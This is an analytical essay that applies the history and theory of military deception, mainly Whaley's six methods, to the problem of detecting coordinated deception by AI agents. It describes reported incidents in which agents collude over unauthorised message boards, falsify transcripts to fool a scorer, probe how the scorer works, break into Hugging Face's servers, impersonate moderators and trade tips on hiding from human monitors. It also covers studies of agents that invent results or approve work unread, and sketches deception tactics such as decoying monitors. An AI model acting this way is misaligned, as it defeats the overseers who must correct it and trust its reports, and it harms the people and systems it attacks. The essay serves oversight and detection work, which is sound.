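# Lessons from historical deception operations for detecting coordinated deception by AI agents

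## The problem of many AI agents deceiving one overseer

Coordinated deception happens when several agents act on a shared plan or story to mislead the same target, which may be a person, a service or an automated check. Intelligence services have long run such operations against one another, and have often failed to detect the ones run against them. People who oversee large numbers of AI agents now face a version of the same problem.

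A company wants to release a piece of software and has five AI agents check it for security flaws. Each works on its own copy and reports that the software is safe. The overseer (the people responsible for knowing what the agents do, together with the automated checks those people run) has to decide whether to release it. If the agents searched separately, their five reports are a good deal of evidence that the software is safe. But perhaps they agreed on the answer beforehand, four of them copied it from the fifth, or all five relied on the same faulty tool. The five reports would then count as only one, which may be false. The reports could read exactly the same in every one of these cases. An overseer who wrongly treats them as independent could release unsafe software. Mistaking honest findings for a plot delays the release, and an overseer who does this often enough might as well not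 use the agents.

### What an overseer can see

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions with tools over many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent plans, adapts as it goes and works "with little to no human oversight". It gives delegating tasks to other agents as an example of what an agent does, so one person's request can lead to work by many agents that nobody started by hand.

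Each run of an agent leaves a transcript, the record of its messages, reasoning and tool use. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. An agent may finish by writing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. The overseer of the five agents therefore has at least three things to compare, which may disagree: the final reports, the transcripts behind them, and the software itself.

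A scorer (Anthropic's word is "grader") is a program that decides whether an agent has passed a test. It may run fixed checks, such as whether code does what it should, or it may be another AI model that reads and marks the agent's work. A monitor, by contrast, is a person or program that reads agents' activity to flag misconduct, since an agent can misbehave during a test whether it passes or fails.

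Monitors get much of their value from the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts or answers. If agents are planning something together, the plan may appear there before it appears in their actions. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists the conditions this depends on. The model must need written reasoning for hard problems, the text must be readable and match the computation the model performed, the monitor must catch the harmful part, and the reasoning must reveal more than the agent's actions alone would. These conditions are getting harder to meet. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability".

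The overseer may also be an AI. Casper and colleagues note that the leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, including in safety tests, and that people may struggle to verify this oversight. Agents may therefore try to deceive a program rather than a person. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents worked together to trick a scorer, but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

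### Denial, deception and the trouble with intent

Intelligence analysts distinguish denial from deception. *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* (Bruce, 2020), a former CIA analyst's account of American efforts to counter foreign deception, gives the standard definitions. Denial is whatever an opponent does to block or degrade the collection of intelligence. Deception means manipulating collection, analysis or public opinion with "false, misleading, or even true but tailored information" to influence what analysts judge or what their readers perceive. If the five agents keep the results of a failed test from the overseer, that is denial. Their report that the software is safe is deception if they know it isn't.

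An overseer cannot detect "true but tailored" reports just by checking whether each statement is true. *Deception 101* (Caddell 2004), a primer for the US Army War College, distinguishes fabrication, which is making false information, from manipulation, which is presenting true information so that it creates a false impression. Its example is from the gasoline shortages of the 1970s, when some manufacturers of cars with high fuel consumption advertised how far the cars could travel on a tank without mentioning that the tank was bigger. Agents could do the same by dividing up the work. The five agents could agree that none of them will examine the flawed part of the software, and each could then accurately report that the part it examined has no flaws.

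According to Caddell, deception must be intentional and must aim at an advantage for the deceiver. A falsehood that meets neither condition is misinformation. We can therefore provisionally define deception, whether by people or AI agents, as deliberately causing a target to hold a false belief so that the target acts, or fails to act, to the deceiver's advantage.

With AI agents the word "deliberately" is where the argument starts. Researchers do not agree that a model has intentions at all, and they do not agree that its chain of thought would be a reliable guide to them if it had. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a survey of the field, therefore define deception by its effects, borrowing from the study of signals between animals. In their account an agent's signal is deceptive when three conditions hold:

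- the receiver's resulting action brings the agent an actual or potential gain;
- that action is a reasonable one, given what the receiver has come to believe;
- that belief is out of line with the agent's own.

This definition doesn't require intent, but its last condition still refers to what the agent believes. Someone applying the definition must therefore find out what information the agent had and how it used that information, which is easier than establishing a motive but still takes some work.

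Chen and colleagues are more useful on how to tell a deceptive signal from an honest mistake. They look for a falsehood that becomes more likely as the reward for it rises, recurs whenever similar circumstances recur, and measurably changes what the receiver does. In principle, an overseer can test for all three by running the agent again with a different reward. For an AI agent, it seems reasonable to take "deliberately" to mean that the agent had the truth available and that the target's false belief helped the agent get what it was after, without necessarily implying an inner experience of scheming.

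### Four ways to arrive at five matching reports

Coordinated deception also requires a shared plan or story and a common target, but the agents don't have to talk to one another. One agent may write the story and give it to the rest, or they may all read the plan from a file. Caddell describes the military counterpart as an array of operations that supplement and complement one another to make an opponent believe one particular alternative to what is really going on.

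Three other situations can look just like coordinated deception from outside. The four differ in whether the agents followed a shared plan and whether any of them intended to mislead.

| Situation | Shared plan? | Intent to mislead? | How the five reports came about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared error | No | No | All five agents search honestly and overlook the same flaw. |
| Open cooperation | Yes | No | One agent runs the tests; the other four rely on its results and say so. |
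| Lone deception | No | Yes | One agent's tool breaks and it invents a clean result; the other four test honestly. |
| Coordinated deception | Yes | Yes | All five know of a flaw and act on a common plan to leave it out. |

Shared error is the first explanation to consider, because models make the same mistakes so often that in people it would look like conspiracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a multiple-choice test on which the models did not coordinate, yet those that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of them.

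Choosing agents from different developers may reduce the errors they share, but recent evidence is discouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same underlying design, shared more of their errors, but so did accurate models, whoever built them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested AI judges on which of two answers was better. Three leading models from three different companies, each right more than 90% of the time, erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. An overseer who catches five agents in the same false statement therefore has little evidence that they planned it, because honest models also make the same errors as each other.

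Lone deception needs no partner, and a blocked task can be enough to set it off. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks in which something ordinary had gone wrong, such as a tool that would not open the file or a document that did not exist. The instructions were harmless and nobody encouraged the agents to lie. When the agents could not open the file that held the answer, the worst model kept quiet about the failure in 97.5% of cases and the best in 27.5%. Some agents, unable to download a document, wrote one themselves and passed it off as the original. These are models of 2025, and the rates for current ones may well differ, but the researchers' way of defining the behaviour has not aged. Write *g* for the user's goal, *τ* for everything the agent really did, *R* for its final report, and let Φ be 1 for success at the task and 0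 for failure. The agent has deceived its user when

Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(*τ*, *g*),

that is, when someone who reads only the report would call the task a success and someone who sees the whole run would call it a failure. The user normally sees only the report.

Five such agents given the same broken tool may all invent the same clean result, each for its own reasons and without knowing about the others. These would be five separate cases of lone deception, so an overseer who searched the agents' messages for a plan would find none and might wrongly conclude that the reports were sound.

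Cooperation between agents is harmless as long as the overseer can see it. Developers often want agents to share results, and if four agents openly rely on a fifth agent's test, the overseer knows to count one test, not five. Cooperation becomes a problem when it is unsanctioned and serves the agents' own advantage, which is what "collusion" usually means. Collusion may or may not involve deception, and *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a borderline case.

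One study uses a game in which two agents each complete a task and then check the other's work, ten times in a row. An agent may accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log of it. The logs run to thousands of characters, but the agents can exchange only about a thousand, so the rule always requires them to reject. Afterwards, each agent learns whether its verdict was correct and earns ten points if it was. The partner's work was correct 87% of the time, so accepting it unread earned 8.7 points on average, while rejecting it earned 1.3. The agents worked out that breaking the rule earned more. In an earlier study of ten models playing the same game, agents began to approve each other's work unread in 93.6% of runs.

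Whether this counts as deception depends on the definition. A definition based on effects comes close to including it, because anyone who relies on those approvals will believe that a check took place when none did, and the agents benefit. It fails Caddell's test, because neither agent was trying to make anyone believe anything. The agents wrote in their private notes that they would accept because rejecting had been marked wrong. Collusion without deception seems the better description. An overseer could catch these two by reading their notes, whereas agents that meant to mislead would have had a motive to hide such reasoning.

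### Why the history of intelligence bears on this

Intelligence services have long had to judge sources in this position. Bruce gives an example from the early 1980s, when staff of the National Security Council, which advises the US president on security, noticed recurring themes in Soviet propaganda aimed at Western academics, journalists and think tanks. The main one was that the Soviet Union was more benign than people supposed. The same themes were appearing in classified reports from secret sources, and the staff asked why two channels that looked separate agreed. The message might have been partly true, the secret sources might have absorbed the public line, or the KGB, the Soviet security service, might have been supplying both channels. Bruce writes from experience and interviews, without the classified records, so his account is better evidence that officials asked the question than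 of what the answer was.

The staff feared common control, in which several apparently separate sources answer to one deceiver or plan. The overseer of the five agents has to worry about the same thing. Intelligence services have developed theories and techniques and set up whole offices to deal with it, and they have still been fooled. Bruce opens with a warning from the analyst Cynthia Grabo that "the most brilliant analysis may founder in the face of deception". The services' failures are as worth studying as their methods.

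Some of these lessons ought to apply to AI agents. A false story has to fit whatever else the target can find out, no matter who tells it, and repeating it five times adds no independent evidence. But the intelligence services learned their lessons from human beings. Human spies have pasts, loyalties and superiors, and two who tell the same detailed lie have very probably been in touch or taken orders from the same person. Five copies of one model can tell the same lie without any contact. An overseer also has advantages the services lacked. It can come close to recording everything an agent thinks and does, and to rerunning the agent through the same events with one detail changed, provided the records are accurate and show the agent's actual reasoning. Which lessons transfer to AI agents has to be tested against the evidence.

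## What coordinated deception by AI agents has looked like so far

The best-documented case took place in one week of July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents and meant each of them to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents also learned to falsify parts of their own transcripts.

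Most of what outsiders know about the agents' conduct comes from Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models. OpenAI let the three work at its offices for six days. They had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, including chains of thought.

### From an impossible task to a joint project

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task names a piece of software and one flaw in it, which the agent has to use to break in and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. Some of the flaws can't be used this way, so those tasks are unintentionally impossible. OpenAI found in its technical report on the incident that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

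One agent worked out that its flaw could never yield the flag and posted a request for ideas where other agents might see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on what had become a message board. The impossible tasks seem to have driven the posting. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198 unsolved ones, which make up only 22% of the test.

Within about four hours, the agents had worked out how to find the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. They could have submitted it and passed, but they held back because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got the flag without breaking in. That belief was reasonable because their instructions included this warning and the published ExploitGym paper describes such a check, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't have one.

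Agents that had already seen the flag called themselves "poisoned", because their transcripts showed that they had the answer too early. These agents lacked a believable false account of how they had found the flag, and from this point on the cheating required deception.

### Coordinators, recruiters and volunteers

The agent that started the board had a limited computation budget left. The next morning, a second agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself, and the first agent sent over its notes. The second agent became the board's main organiser. It pursued three approaches: replacing the software in the task with a version that was easier to break into, falsifying transcripts, and tampering with the scoring.

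The organiser sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed on parts of the work. Greenblatt and the METR investigators estimate that it wrote about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents they picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with the organiser. That is a lot of influence for one agent, but most assignments came from others, and the organiser could not force anyone to obey.

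The agents made up rules as they went. Any of them could call a HOLD or a VETO on a risky step. After one agent impersonated another by mistake, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. The rules did not always work well. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and then went ahead. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent complaining that others had "ignored our pause requests".

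Some experiments needed an agent that was willing to fail. The agents wanted to know how the scorer worked, but an agent stops running once it has submitted its answer, so it learns nothing from being scored. It could arrange for information about the scorer to reach the board afterwards, but it would risk spoiling its own result and gain nothing. The organiser appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left. One agent told a reluctant recruit that the information "saves hundreds". The recruit noted in its chain of thought that its "gut" was against throwing away the rest of its budget, and then apparently decided to keep its promise.

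It's hard to say how selfless this was. Many of the volunteers thought they were poisoned and would fail anyway, so they felt they had little to lose. The agent that first thought of the scheme set it up in its own run but removed it minutes before submitting, because the risk to its own score was too high. On the other hand, agents routinely shared discoveries that were no use for their own tasks, and the investigators saw no sign of agents using others' work without contributing.

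The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same project. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face passwords exposed on the public internet, and the next day the agents got into the company's servers. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined in. The investigators used an AI classifier to sort 100 agents that joined in the busiest hours by their main motive. It classified about 60 as trying to learn about the scorer or get access to it, and about 30 as trying to find solutions or records of other agents' runs. The investigators didn't have time to check these results closely.

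The agents often recognised that they were doing something outside their task. A few refused to take part, including one that wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." A search found between three and six agents that thought of alerting a human, but none of them did.

### How much the agents falsified, and for whom

At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in altering their transcripts. An earlier count, which used looser criteria and included some other kinds of tampering with the scorer, came to around 50%. More than 15% of the organiser's assignments involved falsifying transcripts. At least a dozen agents helped develop the techniques, and nearly a hundred tried them.

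The agents falsified much less. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain entries that misstate what the agent did or the output it got back. All the false entries the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. One used the word "SPOOFTEST" as the false output. The agents also tried to remove entries already in their transcripts, which is what agents with poisoned transcripts most needed to do, but the investigators found no case where this worked. The agents also didn't find a general way past the scorer that week.

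Whenever the agents explained why they wanted to alter a transcript, their aim was to fool the automated scorer. "Our fake could be detailed enough," one of them reasoned. They also often thought about how to get past automated security checks, usually because a check was blocking their next step. Attempts to deceive people were rare. In one of the clearest, an agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as temporary network diagnostics. A second review of this case, done by an AI model for the investigators, suggested that the first had overstated the concern because the other agents on the board had approved the proposal. But if they approved it knowing the description was false, that makes the case more serious. It would be a small example of several agents backing a lie meant for whoever reviewed the code, though nobody accepted the change.

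The agents who worked on their transcripts were preparing a coordinated deception and had got quite far in developing the means, but as far as anyone knows they never carried it out. They had a shared plan, they knew the truth, and they expected to pass by misleading the scorer. It doesn't matter that they didn't mean to fool a person, because an automated check can also be the target of a deception. But the check they feared didn't exist, and a test openly labelled as fake couldn't mislead anyone. Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, also stopped running early on July 12, probably before they could submit anything.

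OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors see. But the investigators found false entries in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them, and they guess that a scorer checking for cheats would have read similar transcripts. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's scorers and monitors use a different record, or if OpenAI and the investigators looked at different attempts. An overseer with a clean copy could find the false entries by comparing it with the altered one, but without a clean copy, somebody would have to notice that an entry looks wrong.

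### What the investigators may have missed

Almost all of the investigators' evidence dates from July 7 to July 13. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and broke further into OpenAI's own systems after July 13, but the investigation covered neither. By July 19, agents had gained enough access that they could probably edit or delete messages on the board, and the investigators used a copy that OpenAI took on July 20. The investigators think it unlikely that agents had changed the board in any way that mattered, but they can't rule it out.

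OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and it let them quote at most thirty extracts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators write that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

Missing data had a larger effect. On their first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, which turned out to cover roughly 30% of the activity related to the attack. An early search of these transcripts for deception didn't pick up the falsified entries. One of the investigators' main findings, that agents had succeeded in falsifying their transcripts, came only on the third visit, when they had a set covering a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

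Most of the transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators left much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run the same model. It was often biased toward whichever agent it was reading about, and its search missed falsified entries by the agent that had started the board. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had. They also warn that it may have made the attacking agents look better coordinated than they were.

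The 7% figure is therefore a minimum, and "small tests" describes only what the investigators could find. A skilful falsification would be the hardest to detect. The investigators reply that if agents had gone from crude tests to perfect forgeries, they should have found some cases in between, and they found none. This argument is fairly good for the week they studied, but it doesn't cover the days after July 13, when the agents had more access.

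### The agents on the German wiki

A second case came to light in September 2026. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd et al., 2026) describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most of the activity was on a German wiki for programmers that people had edited only 20 times in ten years. The agents gave themselves 3,700 different names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026).

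These agents had to look up facts on the web within a time limit. A task usually had five questions, with plenty of time for the first and very little for the rest. The agents could read the internet but weren't supposed to be able to write to it. They found a way to write to it in May, and in mid-June they began to message each other openly and share answers. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, says they made about 13,000 edits over the following week. When a moderator started deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup page with a name that put it near the end of the queue. Another posted a way around the restrictions on its network access, and 14 minutes later a third agent reported that it worked.

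Von Arx and colleagues think this was probably a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesperson also told Reuters that the two were unrelated.

The researchers say that the agents "colluded", meaning that they worked together to do better on their task in ways their developers hadn't intended. The posts make that clear, but it's harder to judge whether the agents also deceived anyone. Someone looking at their results would naturally assume that each agent had found its own answers, and the agents benefited from that assumption. The same problem arose in Luo and colleagues' game, where paired agents approved each other's work without reading it. Those agents' private notes showed what they were thinking, but here outsiders have only the posts, because the chains of thought are internal to OpenAI.

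Some of the posts suggest that the agents had people in mind. Fortune (2026) reports that they exchanged tips on hiding their behaviour from human monitors. This is advice on denial, and there was little like it in the July case. Von Arx and colleagues also report that the agents impersonated the wiki's moderators, which would be deception if it was meant to trick a person or the wiki's software into giving the agents something they wanted. Overall, the case is well-documented collusion with some denial. There may have been deception in places, but the public evidence doesn't establish a shared plan to mislead one target.

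Within days, a further article in Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found traces of agents on 12 more websites. Unauthorised communication between agents therefore looks fairly common, at least among the models OpenAI was running at the time. But a message board is evidence only that agents were in touch, so not every such site should count as a case of deception.

### Test cheating that spread, or early organised deceit

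People who accept these facts still disagree about how to interpret them. OpenAI explains the July incident mainly as reward hacking, which means getting a good score in a way the test's designers didn't intend. It says very persistent models faced impossible tasks and then led each other astray, in a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". *The Hugging Face Incident*, a July post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, had already called the incident a textbook case of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways.

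Considerable evidence supports this reading. The trouble began with tasks that couldn't be solved, and the agents' stated aims repeatedly concerned the scorer. They made little effort to fool people, and planned their fakes openly in their chains of thought. OpenAI later found that models taking ExploitGym could be over 100 times less inclined to break into its infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. Such a change presumably wouldn't remove a settled intention to deceive. However, the agents that falsified transcripts weren't necessarily the same models, and OpenAI's result concerns break-ins, not falsification.

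Others see the beginnings of organised deceit. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* presents the incident as a sign that people are losing control of AI agents, and says the agents tampered with their logs "to cover their tracks". The agents did tamper with their logs for that reason, but they were hiding evidence of cheating from a scorer. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, worries more about the agents' communication. He expects more capable agents to build their own channels increasingly often, and thinks this makes it easier for them to develop goals of their own.

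The agents' behaviour towards each other is the best evidence for this second view. An agent that only wanted a better score wouldn't usually give up its own test to help agents it didn't know. One agent had decided that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but it went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had become more frequent over one of the training runs behind the main model, so the habit was probably learned and could be learned again. A less sinister possibility is that the models carried some of this behaviour over from being trained to work with other agents when OpenAI gives them a tool for doing so.

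The first reading seems right about why the agents started. It is less reassuring about what they had built by the third day: working tools that any agent on the board could use, and a division of labour for falsifying records. A falsified transcript misleads a human reader as effectively as it misleads a scorer. The two readings differ most over what the same agents would have done if they had believed a person would check their work. The investigation didn't cover how the agents would behave in other circumstances, and the investigators couldn't run the main model to find out because OpenAI had deactivated it and locked it away.

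## Whaley's account of how deception is built

During the July incident, the agents falsified records, tested their fakes and recruited volunteers to learn how the scorer worked. Military deceivers do much the same, and Barton Whaley tried to describe the parts that all their operations have in common. Whaley, an American scholar, wrote his doctoral thesis on Germany's 1941 surprise attack on the Soviet Union. He worked out the theory in Dublin in the summer of 1979 with J. Bowyer Bell, who studied terrorism and revolution. It appeared in 1982 in Whaley's article "Toward a General Theory of Deception" and in a book by both men.

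In *Cheating and Deception*, Bell and Whaley (1991) define deception as the "advantageous distortion of perceived reality". Generals and historians had collected tricks for centuries, but magicians were the only people the two men could find who had tried to explain how tricks work.

### Three ways to hide, three ways to show

Bell and Whaley divide deception into hiding what is real and showing what is false. A target recognises a thing by its characteristics, such as the noise of a submarine or the signature on a letter. Hiding and showing affect those characteristics in different ways.

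The three ways of hiding are:

- **Masking** makes the real thing vanish into its background. The deceiver conceals its characteristics or matches them to the surroundings, as when a navy paints its ships grey.
- **Repackaging** makes the real thing look like something else. The deceiver adds new characteristics and takes away old ones, so that the target sees something harmless, dangerous or irrelevant.
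- **Dazzling** is for a target that already knows the thing is there. The deceiver blurs its characteristics or adds alternatives, so that the target is less certain about it. Codes work this way: an eavesdropper can tell that an important message is passing but can't tell what it is.

The three ways of showing are:

- **Mimicking** copies the characteristics of something that exists. One may be enough, as with a hunter's duck call.
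- **Inventing** creates a false thing that has no original, such as a rubber tank or an officer who never lived.
- **Decoying** gives the target an additional, false alternative and makes the target more certain of it, which draws attention away from the real one.

According to the original text, all showing involves hiding, because a false thing has to cover up the truth, but hiding "almost never involves showing". People often summarise the theory differently, as the claim that every deception both hides and shows, and Bell writes in the 1991 introduction that both are always present.

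Bell's later version is more accurate for an overseer who relies on reports. An agent that leaves a failed test out of a report hides the failure, but it also shows a clean run that never happened, because the overseer expects the report to be complete. An agent can hide without showing, for example by keeping a file where nobody looks and never mentioning it, which is denial in Bruce's sense.

### Planning from the goal backwards

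A deceiver chooses among the six methods last. *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980) distinguishes three aims in any deception. The immediate aim is to shape what the target believes, the intermediate aim is to influence what it does, and the ultimate aim is to benefit from that action. These aims are achieved in that order, but the planner has to work them out in reverse. A U.S. Army manual on battlefield deception accordingly defines the objective as an action by the enemy's decision-makers that friendly forces can exploit. *Deception* (Monroe, 2012), a thesis on American military practice, puts the planning steps in the order "do, think, see".

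Bell and Whaley give the example of a general who sends a captain to the left to stir up dust and has a major attack on the right an hour later. Worked backwards, the plan goes like this:

1. The general wants to win the battle by attacking on the right.
2. The enemy must therefore move troops to the left, or keep them there.
3. To do that, the enemy must believe that a large force is coming from the left.
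4. To believe it, the enemy must see something that such a force would produce, and must have some way of seeing it. Dust is visible from a long way off.
5. The method is mimicking, since dust is one characteristic of an army on the move. The real force has to stay out of sight until it attacks.

*U.S. Naval Institute's Are We Deceiving Anyone (1989)* describes the last step in Whaley's terms. The planner studies the real operation's pattern and decides what to remove or add by masking, repackaging or dazzling. The planner then builds a second pattern for the false operation by mimicking, inventing or decoying. The false story must be credible, consistent, simple and verifiable by the enemy from other sources. Someone who controls many agents can supply those sources too.

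The July agents' plans fit this sequence well. The agents wanted to pass the test, so they needed the scorer to mark them as having passed. The scorer would do that only if it classified their flags as the product of a real break-in, so the transcript it read had to contain a break-in and no sign that the agent already had the answer. When the target is a program, "belief" can mean just the classification it acts on.

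Bell and Whaley stress that the planner can only anticipate the target's reaction. The enemy general may see the dust and ignore it. Daniel and colleagues add that the target may misread or dismiss a false signal, receive it garbled, or never receive it. Deceivers therefore want to know how the target is reacting to their story. Grant and Henderson, in *Evaluating Deception Theories for Applicability to Cyber Operations*, list feedback as one of the five features of an effective deception in Bell and Whaley's theory, along with an objective, a target, a plan and the means to carry it out. The July agents wanted feedback from their volunteers. An overseer could treat attempts to find out how a check works as an early but weak sign that an agent is preparing to deceive it, since honest agents also have reasons to wonder how a scorer will mark them.

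The target can also use the sequence. An overseer can start with its own decisions and ask which of them, if wrong, would benefit the agents, what it would have to believe to make that mistake, and which pieces of evidence would lead it to that belief. In the case of the five agents, the decision to release the software depends on their reports, so those are the first thing to check.

Overseers can expect too much planning, and finding no plan doesn't rule out deception. Bell and Whaley admit that most cheating is spontaneous and that historians tend to see more planning in it afterwards than there was. The agents that Guo and colleagues tested invented results when a tool broke, with no sign of an elaborate plan.

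### Unsure, or sure and wrong

There are two kinds of deception, which aim to produce different states of mind in the target. The first, which Daniel and Herbig call "ambiguity-increasing" or A-type, gives the target more possibilities to worry about, so that it delays its decision or spreads its forces thinly. Before the invasion of Sicily in 1943, the British suggested that the Allies might land at several other places in the Mediterranean, and twice pretended to postpone the landings. German officers later testified to confusion about where and when the attack would come.

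The second kind is "misleading", or M-type. It reduces ambiguity by making one wrong alternative attractive. In 1941 the Germans could not hide their troops on the Soviet border, so they made the build-up look like an exercise connected with an invasion of Britain. They also exploited Stalin's expectation that Germany would issue an ultimatum before attacking. Daniel and Herbig quote Whaley as concluding that this made Stalin "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong".

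In practice, misleading a target and confusing it overlap. Deceivers mostly aim to mislead, because a target that commits everything to the wrong alternative is exposed everywhere else. But careful commanders keep forces in reserve, and a misleading story that the target only half believes may just confuse it. Daniel and Herbig therefore treat the two types as ends of a scale. They place Fortitude South, which suggested that the main Allied landing of 1944 would come at Calais, about three-quarters of the way towards the misleading end.

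Agents that submitted five matching false reports that the software is safe would be trying to make the overseer confident in a false conclusion. A deception meant to increase ambiguity might instead produce two reports that the software is safe, one that it is dangerous and two that contradict themselves. An overseer who looks only for suspicious agreement would miss this, and honest agents disagree often enough that the confusion would not look strange.

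Whether confusion helps the agents depends on what happens while the overseer hesitates. Delay stops the release if the software can't go out without approval, but it gives the agents time if they keep working during the inquiry. The Federation of American Scientists' *Military Deception* quotes a later Army manual on how deception can make a target put off a decision until it is too late to matter. A sensible precaution is to choose defaults that prevent the agents from gaining anything while the overseer is undecided.

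Gerwehr and Glenn (2002), in *Unweaving the Web*, a study for the US Army, divide deceptions by effect in a third way, into masking, misdirecting and confusing. Their "masking" is broader than Whaley's and covers any concealment of a signal. The division is useful because each effect gives the target a different task. Against masking, the target has to find a hidden signal; against misdirection, it has to tell true signals from false ones; and against confusion, it has to choose between several plausible explanations. Gerwehr and Glenn warn that more surveillance of the same kind adds little against misdirection, because each extra camera is another chance to plant a false sighting. Similarly, a second monitor that reads the same transcripts may catch a failure the first one overlooked, but it helps little if the transcripts themselves are false.

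### The six methods among AI agents

For each method, the table gives a historical example from Bell and Whaley and a rough equivalent among AI agents. The traces are predictions based on the definitions and on the idea, which Whaley shared, that a false story leaves details that do not fit. "Observed" means that agents have done something similar, whether or not they fooled anyone.

| Method | Historical example | Among AI agents | Trace it should leave | Status |
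|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | A Soviet submarine sailed for Cuba directly under a merchant ship, whose noise covered its own. | An agent leaves a failure out of its report, so the run looks like any other. | The transcript or the files contain a failure that the report lacks. | Observed in single agents by Guo and colleagues |
| Repackaging | Armed warships posed as small freighters until an enemy came close. | An agent describes a harmful change as routine maintenance. | The change does things that its description does not explain. | Observed as an attempt in July 2026; nobody accepted the change |
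| Dazzling | In 1944 American planners sent movement orders to five "Third Armies", only one of them real. | Agents give many conflicting accounts of one event. | The accounts multiply but no new evidence comes with them. | Hypothetical |
| Mimicking | In 1944 the Germans flew captured American bombers close to American formations. | An agent poses as a moderator, an overseer or another agent. | The name on a message does not match the run or account that sent it. | Observed on the German wiki; intent to mislead unclear |
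| Inventing | The British put false papers on a corpse and let it wash up in Spain, where the Germans would hear of it. | An agent makes up a document or a test result. | Nothing earlier in the record could have produced it. | Observed in single agents by Guo and colleagues; only as small tests in July 2026 |
| Decoying | In 1864 General Sherman could strike on either side of the railway to Atlanta and kept the defenders guessing wrong. | Some agents raise a minor alarm to draw monitors away from the others. | The alarm leads nowhere and coincides with activity elsewhere. | Hypothetical |

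The historical column illustrates the methods but shouldn't count as proof of the theory. Grant and Henderson complain that writers on deception often repeat overused examples, some of which lack historical evidence.

None of the observed examples is a coordinated deception that agents carried through to the end, and most involve one agent acting alone. The two hypothetical rows may lack observed examples partly because of where people have looked. Searching a transcript for false entries will turn up inventions, but a successful decoy would look like an ordinary false alarm, and to recognize it someone would have to check what else was happening at the time.

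In *A Taxonomy of Deception in Cyberspace* (2006), Rowe, a computer scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes a more elaborate form of decoying. A "second-order" deception takes into account that the target has noticed another deception. For example, a defender might tell an intruder obvious lies about why a computer isn't working, to seem inept, while also deceiving the intruder more subtly. AI agents could in principle let a monitor catch them in something trivial for the same reason. This is also hypothetical, but it is a reason to keep looking after finding one deception.

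### Where the classes overlap and what they miss

Bell and Whaley say that there are only six ways to cheat, but their own examples show how hard these are to tell apart. They classify dust as masking when the Mongols use it to hide their numbers, but as mimicking when a general uses it to suggest an army. In the answers to the book's quiz, they write that a woman who smuggled explosives into a prison was "employing a means of repackaging, but the real category was masking". In another answer, the soldiers who carry branches towards Macbeth's castle are masked while they stand still and start dazzling once they march.

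The six classes describe a deception's effect on the target, which depends on what the target already knows. An overseer therefore can't always tell from an agent's action alone which method it is using. Forging a missing document, for example, could count as mimicking, because the forgery imitates the document it replaces, or as inventing, because its contents are made up. Drawing conclusions from the number of incidents in each class would be unwise. The classes are more useful as a list of things to look for.

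It is also hard to find evidence against the claim that the list is complete. Bell and Whaley say that anything outside the six classes isn't a true deception, which makes the list complete by definition.

Misleading with true statements is a more serious test of Whaley's theory. Monroe takes an example from Kant, by way of the philosophers Chisholm and Feehan. Someone who wants people to think he is leaving on a journey packs his luggage where they can see it. The luggage is real and he has said nothing. Whaley's theory can account for this if "showing the false" refers to the impression, not the statement. But an agent that misleads this way leaves no false sentence in its trace, so the overseer has to compare what the agent reported with what it had seen, and ask why it chose those facts.

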